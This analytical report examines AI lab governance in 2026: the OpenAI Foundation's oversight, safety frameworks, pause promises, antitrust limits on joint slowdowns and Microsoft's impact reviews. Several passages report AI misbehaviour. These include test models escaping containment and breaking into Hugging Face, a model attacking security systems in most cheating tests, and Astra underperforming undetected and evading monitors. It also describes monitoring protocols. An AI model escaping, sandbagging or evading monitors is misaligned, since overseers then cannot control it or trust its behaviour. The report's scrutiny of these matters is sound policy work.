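In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier but carried on testing. Not For Private Gain considers this incident more serious than similar ones at Anthropic and Meta.

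The committee's power to halt a release didn't apply here because the models had not been released, but its general oversight should have helped. The attorneys general had given it oversight of "model development", which includes decisions about whether to continue testing after a warning. OpenAI has not made public whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. Either the committee relied on managers who didn't tell it, or it knew and failed to stop the tests, though the signs must have been harder to interpret then than they are now.

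OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation, so its members may have to examine their own part in the matter. California's attorney general had also opened an inquiry by early September, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even a well-informed committee would have trouble following work that moves this fast, because all its members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the members. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. According to *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), the new hires will run grant programmes, finance and operations, and the board is still looking for an executive director.

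At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had staff who worked on AI safety research. He replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The campaigners take this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten that the Foundation is also supposed to supervise the company. That may be unfair, since the question was about research staff. But Taylor's March update on the Foundation's work doesn't mention supervision either. It describes the work as applying AI to hard problems and preparing society for new ones.

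The memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation employees and provide other services free of charge, within reason. If the two disagree about how much the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. That board could therefore give the committee its own team of investigators, so a shortage of money can't explain the lack of staff.

### The campaigners' review and the missing annual report

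Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review checks OpenAI's conduct against 20 provisions of the two agreements. Its verdicts are fairly mild, though one would expect its five authors to find as many breaches as they could. They are campaigners from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and they call the restructuring "a major loss for the public".

| Verdict | Provisions | What they cover |
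|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters, the Foundation's power over directors, the shared mission, publication of the Charter, the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Includes the SSC's contractual approval right, meetings with the attorney general and directors' training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Deciding safety questions by the mission alone, resources for the Foundation, a majority of independent directors |
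| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest rules and the company's board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second Foundation-only director, the annual report |

"Presumed compliant" means only that no public information suggests OpenAI is breaking a provision, so for eight of the 20 provisions, people who have studied the agreements closely cannot tell whether OpenAI is complying. Christiano's appointment has since settled one of the two open items.

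The charge about the mission-only rule is the most serious but has the weakest evidence. The campaigners infer it from the Hugging Face incident and similar ones. But a company can make a terrible safety mistake without anyone thinking of the shareholders, and only minutes or testimony could show what the directors considered. The charge about resources is more convincing, since new staff would normally leave some public record.

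OpenAI mostly emphasizes the Foundation's powers. It stresses that the Foundation controls the business, and the OpenAI Foundation describes the SSC as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The campaigners accept that these powers exist but doubt that the Foundation uses them enough. OpenAI has said little in response beyond Kolter's few sentences of testimony.

The annual report should have given a fuller answer. The memorandum requires the company to publish at least one report a year showing progress toward its mission. The campaigners suggested that the first should explain the committee's role before the Hugging Face incident, how directors handle their double loyalties, and whether the Foundation's powers will survive the stock-market listing OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

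No such report had appeared by early September, and there was still no sign of one in early December. The obvious deadline was late October, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI might reply that "at least annually" sets no date, and that it has until the end of 2026. Anthropic has already published its own report.

### The profit cap and the Foundation's money

The restructuring also abolished the cap on investors' profits, which the Tech Oversight Project (2025), another campaign group, had described as a guarantee that excess value would go to humanity. In return, the Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

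Whether this was a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the capped returns of everyone with a claim on profits had added up to $1 trillion. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have received nothing from the first trillion and everything after that. Now it gets 26% from the start. If OpenAI produces $800 billion for its owners, the Foundation gets $208 billion instead of nothing. The two arrangements give it the same amount at about $1.35 trillion (1 ÷ 0.74). If OpenAI produces $10 trillion, the Foundation gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion.

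The cap would thus have paid out in the case of extreme success, if AGI did most of the world's valuable work and its owners collected most of the world's income. People who worry about concentrated wealth fear this outcome most. OpenAI promised the Foundation extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up part of the loss. Not For Private Gain regrets the end of the cap but concedes that the Foundation can begin spending sooner.

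A tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) valued the nonprofit's shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million and gave about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations that year.

In March 2026 Taylor said that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, "AI resilience" and community programmes. This included the first part of an earlier commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to resilience, which covers biosecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on children. (The $1 billion for cyberdefence in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*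 (2026) is a separate pledge by the company.)

The Foundation seems to be on schedule. It has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). The grants include more than $125 million for open scientific datasets, which Mahajan and Trefethen expect to help researchers prevent and treat disease (*Public Data for Health*, 2026). Another $50 million went to 163 American nonprofits that are exploring how AI could help their communities, the OpenAI Foundation announced in October (*Supporting Communities*, 2026).

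Not For Private Gain argues that this is slow for an organisation whose leaders expect AGI soon. A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. The law requires private foundations to pay out around 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion. That rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not legally a private foundation, and almost all its wealth is in shares of a company that has not yet listed. The Foundation also had almost no staff in February, so it would find it hard to give away $8 billion well. Still, if Altman is right that OpenAI will have something he would call AGI by the end of 2026, grants that arrive in the 2030s will be too late to help people prepare for it.

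Jobs have become less prominent in the OpenAI Foundation's plans. They were one of four areas in March, but by 1 October the Foundation's website listed three priority programmes, in life sciences, resilience and civil society. It has not dropped the subject, however. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. The campaigners object that OpenAI is using charitable money for something its business would otherwise have paid for, while Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appear to be paying for their part out of company funds. The programme does not cover workers in other countries, such as call-centre staff in Manila.

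They have a similar worry about OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their equity. OpenAI has not said where its own 5% would come from. If it came out of the Foundation's 26%, the Foundation would lose nearly a fifth of its stake and the other shareholders would lose nothing.

The size of that stake also complicates the Foundation's role as supervisor. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a financial interest in a launch. A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.7 billion, more than it planned to give away in a year. Its directors could sincerely believe that the lost money would have cured diseases. The mission-only rule doesn't exclude that argument, because the Foundation considers curing diseases part of its mission.

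With the same wealth, the Foundation could do what critics have asked of the developers by paying independent economists to estimate a planned model's effect on employment before the company trains it. It has a contractual right to the research, tools and staff the economists would need, and it appoints the directors who would read their estimate. Taylor's plans for jobs, however, involve funding "practical solutions", which help people adapt to models the company has already decided to build.

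## Risk frameworks and promises to pause

Companies use frontier safety frameworks to decide whether to release such models and, occasionally, whether to keep building them. These policies are the closest thing to an environmental impact statement that the developers have published. They require someone to write a study before someone else makes a decision, but the study covers very few effects.

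### From a list of dangers to a decision

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it sixteen months later with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI first decides which capabilities to track. Each must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities meet these criteria: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself.

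OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each of them. A model reaches "High" when it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and "Critical" when it creates an unprecedented one. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, or run the whole process through laboratory equipment without a person.

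Staff then test the model, mostly with automated tests. These use a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. OpenAI can add slower studies with outside experts or laboratory work. It treats each score as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because people often get more out of a model later than its developer did.

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The safeguards must address both malicious users and a model that causes harm on its own. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the test results and the safeguards plan and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He also appoints the group's members and can decide without them, though the board can reverse his decisions.

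OpenAI promises to publish its results and reasoning for major releases, with redactions where it thinks they're necessary. It doesn't promise to publish them before it decides on a release, so the public can't comment in time to affect the decision.

The standard for safeguards is also vague. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the revision, objects that nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had advertised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means. Without a measurable threshold that it could fail to meet, such as reducing successful attacks to one in a thousand, a company can usually conclude that it has minimized a risk sufficiently.

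### What the frameworks leave out

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have broadly similar frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, relies on periodic risk reports and provides for outside reviewers. Google DeepMind tests models for a list of critical capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised in September 2025. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta lists catastrophic scenarios and asks whether a model would uniquely enable somebody to carry one out.

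| Framework | Effects covered | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Periodic reports on models in internal and external use |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Before release; during development for Critical models |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | During development, before release, and before large-scale internal use for some risks |
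| Meta (February 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | During development and before release |

None of the four sets a threshold for unemployment, inequality or the concentration of power, and OpenAI's criteria make the reason fairly clear. Suppose a customer-support model put ten million people who each earned $20,000 a year out of work. They would lose $200 billion in wages in the first year, which is arguably severe enough, and the route from model to harm is plausible. But no laboratory test measures this harm. It would also fail the last criterion, however large it grew, because it would arrive over several years, during which governments could in principle retrain or compensate the workers.

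Concentration of power might meet that last criterion, since people with enough power can prevent anyone from taking it back. But it fails on measurement, because how much power a model gives its owner depends on who buys it, what rivals sell and what the law allows, and a test of the model's abilities measures none of these.

OpenAI sets the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves lesser harms to its other safety work. This is sensible for a process that can stop a launch, because managers would soon learn to ignore a trigger that any significant harm could set off. OpenAI does carry out that other work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model it released that September, includes tests of how the model responds to users under 18 on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance.

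Those tests protect individual users, however, but not the worker whose employer buys the model. The omission also matters beyond the companies, because governments have copied their approach. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. If a company leaves out unemployment because it's hard to measure, a legislator who starts from the company's list may leave it out too.

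### How persuasion came off the list and partly returned

OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion, which included mass manipulation and disinformation. The 2025 revision removed that category (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet the new criteria and that many of its dangers needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for technical standards that show where a picture or video came from.

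In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz replied by citing the old Critical threshold, which a model would have reached if it could produce content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. He doubted that society could defend itself against such a model even with warning, and thought a developer should track the ability long before it became a problem. He also put the question to o3, an OpenAI model. Its response described the company's argument as coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject of research.

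A language model's opinion of its maker's policy is weak evidence, but Mowshowitz's main point is good. Correctly labeling a message as AI-generated doesn't help a reader who finds the message irresistible. OpenAI could answer that no model was anywhere near the old threshold, but that would be a reason to keep running a test that takes little effort. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own, so it evidently thought the ability could be measured well enough to try.

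Legal requirements then led OpenAI to address the subject again. On 28 May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. This second framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, including interference in elections. It also sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident.

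It is narrower in other respects. It applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases where a model might evade human oversight. It doesn't require OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document applies the relevant parts of it to particular legal duties.

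OpenAI also brought manipulation back without any capability thresholds, though it set three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor the model after release. Monitoring makes some sense for influence operations, because each post may look harmless until somebody sees the whole campaign, but the evidence then arrives only after the campaign has begun. Harm from "a single incident" is also a poor measure for manipulation, because public debate can be slightly worse for years without any incident to count.

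### Astra: what the framework required

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

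OpenAI had not yet established that Astra could do either, but could not rule it out. Its May framework describes a practice of treating a model as over the threshold in that situation. On that basis, the rule for Critical models applied from 7 August. For hacking, that rule was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

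No such standard existed. The framework's appendix sets out safeguards for High models only. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it hadn't done so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had started the revision and that most of the existing document dated from 2023.

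OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls and let the rest continue. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it had also suspended reinforcement learning (a stage in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs went ahead.

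The two-week suspension is weak evidence that the threshold works. OpenAI says it followed the Hugging Face incident, in which other models had escaped from a test. A visible accident stopped the training, and measuring a dangerous ability led to stricter conditions for continuing.

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on how one reads "specified". The company could say that it wrote and applied new controls and paused whatever fell short, so nothing went ahead without a safeguard. A stricter reader would expect a written Critical standard before development resumed, so that someone could check the work against it. On 18 August OpenAI was still describing requirements it had "defined and started implementing". The stricter reading seems closer to the framework's wording, because "halt further development" is hard to reconcile with continued training on a smaller scale.

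### Safeguards written in three weeks

OpenAI changed a good deal. It isolated the computers that ran code written by its models, so that one breach would not give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. A misbehaving model could therefore run for about an hour before anyone stopped it. That is a long time for software, but much shorter than the week OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face breach.

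OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a substantial amount, and it suggests the company took the danger seriously, whether or not it complied with the text.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that browsers use to run web pages. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the result.

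OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test the model, but nobody else had a chance to object. In its four posts about Astra between 7 August and the launch, OpenAI didn't say what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the decision.

OpenAI restricted what the public could do with GPT-6 Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could use the model for defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but not to write attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue.

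Limiting access reduces the risk of misuse, but it also means that OpenAI chooses which organizations may defend themselves with the best tool. The company acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate security work, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A small hospital has the same software flaws as a bank but is less likely to be chosen as a tester. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to assess this social effect.

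### How good was the evidence?

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59% (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Attempts aren't independent in practice, but the risk from repeated attempts is why OpenAI needs its further filters, which can block a request or ban an account.

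Another test recreated the circumstances of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A clean record is more reassuring the more tests it covers. A model that misbehaves in 3% of cases still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 tests without a lapse. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It also expanded its discussion of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

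The most worrying result is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, since so much of the plan relied on monitoring. OpenAI concedes this in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating thoughts there. When researchers told it to underperform deliberately in a test, it could do so undetected, and when they told it to commit certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's monitors. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and across OpenAI's alignment tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But people most fear a model that tries to evade monitoring on its own, and that is where monitoring that depends on the model not trying to defeat it offers the least protection.

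OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this against its own interest. The overview lists seven things to know about the safety of the launch. Several concern hacking or whether the model stays within its limits, but none concerns employment, even though OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

OpenAI has since proposed moving the review from release to training, when the decision is still easy to change. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make this document a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those airlines and nuclear plants need, but was still working on a framework to codify it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges the safeguards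 by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

### Promises to stop

OpenAI's rule for Critical models is one of several promises to stop, and the companies have loosened most of the older ones. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, saying the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026).

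*The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous web page, calls Anthropic's old promise to pause unconditional. It says the new one applies only if Anthropic's leaders decide both that the company is ahead in the race and that the danger has become "material". The page quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

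Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than the page suggests. The 2023 text already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, and a 2024 revision let it consider lower safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without comparable ones. Still, the change is large, because the behaviour of rivals used to be grounds for an exception to the rule and is now part of the rule itself.

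Asking only the leading company to pause makes some sense, because a leader that stops gives everyone more time, while a second-place company that stops may just leave the leader further ahead. But the leader has to recognize that it is ahead. If three companies are within a few months of each other, each can sincerely believe that another is in front, and then none of them has to stop. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safer project has a similar problem, because it requires the company that is behind to recognize this and give way.

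OpenAI weakened its own rule more subtly. Under the original version, which OpenAI (2025) still described in February 2025, the company could continue developing a model only if it scored "high" or below with its safeguards in place. In April it replaced this with a requirement to halt development until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI called its old practice of re-testing the safeguarded model flawed. This criticism was partly justified, because a model that refuses to answer looks harmless until someone gets around the refusal. But a test score is much more likely to force a company to stop against its will than a judgment about whether its safeguards are good enough.

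The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Between two companies with the same clause, this prevents a race to the bottom, because only the more careful one may reduce its safeguards, and it can't drop below the other's. But the clause lets the least careful company in the world set the minimum for everyone else. And if five companies each increase the risk by an amount too small to be meaningful, the combined increase may still be meaningful.

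| Company | What it would do alone | How rivals change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Pause without adequate safeguards | Exception for extreme emergencies |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Publish risk reports; pause if it leads and the danger is material | No duty to pause unless it leads |
| OpenAI | Halt a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | May lower safeguards, but must stay above the rival's |
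| Google DeepMind | Withhold a dangerous model until it approves the case for its safety | Considers some protections much less useful unless others adopt them |
| Meta | Stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk | A model may not "uniquely" enable a disaster if a rival's already does |

The next model to trigger OpenAI's halt may be one that automates AI research. OpenAI sets the Critical threshold there at fully automated research and gives two signs of it: an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, and progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm the second sign, it would have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, so OpenAI is working towards a point at which its policy would require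 it to stop unless it had first written the missing standard.

### Slowing down together

Anthropic's main argument for AI companies to slow down together is the prospect of AI that builds its own successors. Its June 2026 piece *When AI builds itself* cites a test of whether AI systems can reproduce research results. Their scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company wants AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their successors. Preparing for a slowdown commits Anthropic to less than its old policy did, but unlike that policy, it could affect the whole industry.

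In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Pachocki of OpenAI and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Ben Mann. All signed as individuals, so the statement binds neither company. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

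Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, yet each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Public statements of goodwill don't change those incentives, and a company won't stop a training run worth billions of dollars on a rival's word. An agreement can change the incentives if each party can check on the others, so the signatories' request for tools has a practical purpose.

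The government had already shown that it could interrupt development without such tools. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that year to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities. These interruptions applied whether or not a company thought it was leading. They also came from national security rules, so they protected the public only from the dangers officials were looking for.

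OpenAI has moved towards collective limits as well. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, proposes that developers act jointly to pace development, supported by government measures that change their incentives and help them monitor each other. At the end of November the company suggested that the first shared check should be how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it did not specify a passing score. A strict version of the check might have held back Astra, which was harder to monitor than the model before it, while a lenient one would have let it through with the same explanation that OpenAI gave.

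### The antitrust problem

Joint action to slow AI may violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to produce less, or later, is a standard example. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The suit alleges that the companies, through their leaders' public support for slowing AI, made an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

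The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a case cannot go forward on parallel behaviour by competitors alone, without facts that suggest an agreement. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on slowing down, but that is not the same as promising to delay a product, and OpenAI had released Astra only 15 days before the lawsuit.

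If the companies made an agreement, safety would be a poor antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a court may not accept that competition is itself unreasonable. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

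Companies have safer options. A company can slow down by itself, as OpenAI did in the summer. Companies can also jointly ask the government for rules that restrict them all. The Supreme Court has protected such requests since *Noerr* (1961), a case about railroads that campaigned for laws against truckers. "Pacing the Frontier" is one such request. Private talks about safety are harder to classify. Two companies that share a method for isolating a dangerous model do not restrict anything, but if they agree that neither will train past a certain score, they limit what customers can buy.

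Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, since companies may need a waiver to agree on pace but not to exchange methods. The shared limits that OpenAI now wants would be an agreement on pace unless a government imposed them. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because an exemption for talks about pace could also help companies that only wanted higher prices and fewer competitors.

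## Ethics and impact reviews inside companies

A company can review its own projects without its rivals' consent or an antitrust waiver. Microsoft, Google and Meta all run internal reviews that cover more kinds of harm than a frontier safety framework does and can, at least formally, change or stop a project. Chinese law requires such reviews. Internal reviews come closest to what critics ask for, but the American companies designed theirs mainly for products and their uses, so it is doubtful that they cover the decision to train a more general model.

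### Microsoft's Impact Assessment

In June 2022 Microsoft released the second version of its Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft 2022), the internal rules for its product teams. A team building any AI system had to assess the system's impact on "people, organizations, and society" early, typically while still deciding what the product was for. The team needed its reviewers' approval before starting development. It then had to update the assessment whenever it added an intended use and before each new stage of release. Unlike the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the standard also required an update at least once a year.

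Teams filled in a template, which Microsoft (2022) released at the same time. A team first described the system and every intended use. For each use, it listed the people affected, with possible benefits and harms side by side, and recorded how much control people would keep over the system. It then considered predictable failures and misuse. Finally, it collected the harms in one table, matched them to the Standard's 17 goals where possible, and suggested ways to reduce each harm.

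A team filling in the template for the customer-support model should list call-centre workers among the people affected and lost jobs among the harms. But none of the 17 goals deals with unemployment. The nearest covers the allocation of opportunities, including employment, and applies only to systems whose output directly affects who gets them, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Without a goal that addresses the lost jobs, the team would follow the template's instruction to discuss unmitigated harms among themselves and with potential reviewers. They could do that and build the model unchanged, whereas a federal agency would at least have to publish its study first under NEPA.

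The template also depends on intended uses, so it suits a spelling checker much better than AGI. A team training a general-purpose model could enter "answering questions and carrying out tasks" as the intended use. Nearly everyone on Earth would then count as affected, but the template's table of affected people has only ten rows.

Each part of Microsoft decides who reviews an assessment. At a minimum, the product manager checks that it is complete. Reviewers confirm that people with different expertise worked on the document. This check covers how the team wrote the document, not whether the harms are acceptable. Reviewers can withhold approval, but the Standard is more lenient later in the process. Under several of its goals, a team that misses its own release criteria must agree on a plan to manage the gap, but missing them does not automatically block the launch.

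Riskier systems go to the central Office of Responsible AI. A team has to report a "Sensitive Use" if the system could affect someone's legal status or access to things like credit, housing and employment, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office can then add requirements. Some uses are also "Restricted", meaning a law or internal policy limits them.

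These rules changed products. In a blog post about the Standard, Microsoft (2022) said it had decided to examine carefully every system that claims to infer people's emotions. It withdrew the features of its facial-analysis service that guessed a person's emotional state, because scientists disagree about what an emotion is and whether a face reveals it.

### What Microsoft reviews in 2026

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, which now has one chapter for AI that the company develops and another for applications it takes from other developers, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The development chapter covers models, the platforms customers build on, and finished applications. Extra requirements apply to frontier models, AI agents and emotionally sensitive conversations. The rules therefore clearly cover a general-purpose model even before anyone turns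 it into a product.

The three triggers for a Sensitive Use still apply. The office's Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same twelve months, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. To manage this volume, the company asks employees a few factual questions and then automatically directs them to the requirements that apply. Because these totals count submissions and not refusals, they are a much better measure of the reviewers' workload than of their power.

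Microsoft's examples show more clearly what reviewers look for. For MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model that reached public preview in August 2026, the main risks were harmful content, misuse for hacking, and the dangers of using the model as an agent. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, had to go through a Sensitive Use review. The reviewers concentrated on attacks that hijack the agent, harmful content and accuracy, and did not list the effect on people who do this work for a living.

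Microsoft comes closest to addressing the call-centre question when it describes its own website, where an AI agent answers customers' questions about products and prices. It reports as a benefit that the agent reduced the number of chats that needed human support. Its precautions were a gradual launch, monitoring, links to sources and a way for customers to reach a person, all of which protect customers. When teams adopt another developer's application, they "may consider" how it could shift workflows or roles, but they don't have to.

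The 2026 rules cover models, but the account of MAI-Thinking-1 describes how Microsoft made the model safer to release and doesn't explain how it decided the model was worth training. Microsoft has also commissioned two broader studies of AI's impact on human rights. The second covers generative AI and dates from 2024, a year after the company put the technology into its search engine.

### Google's forum and councils

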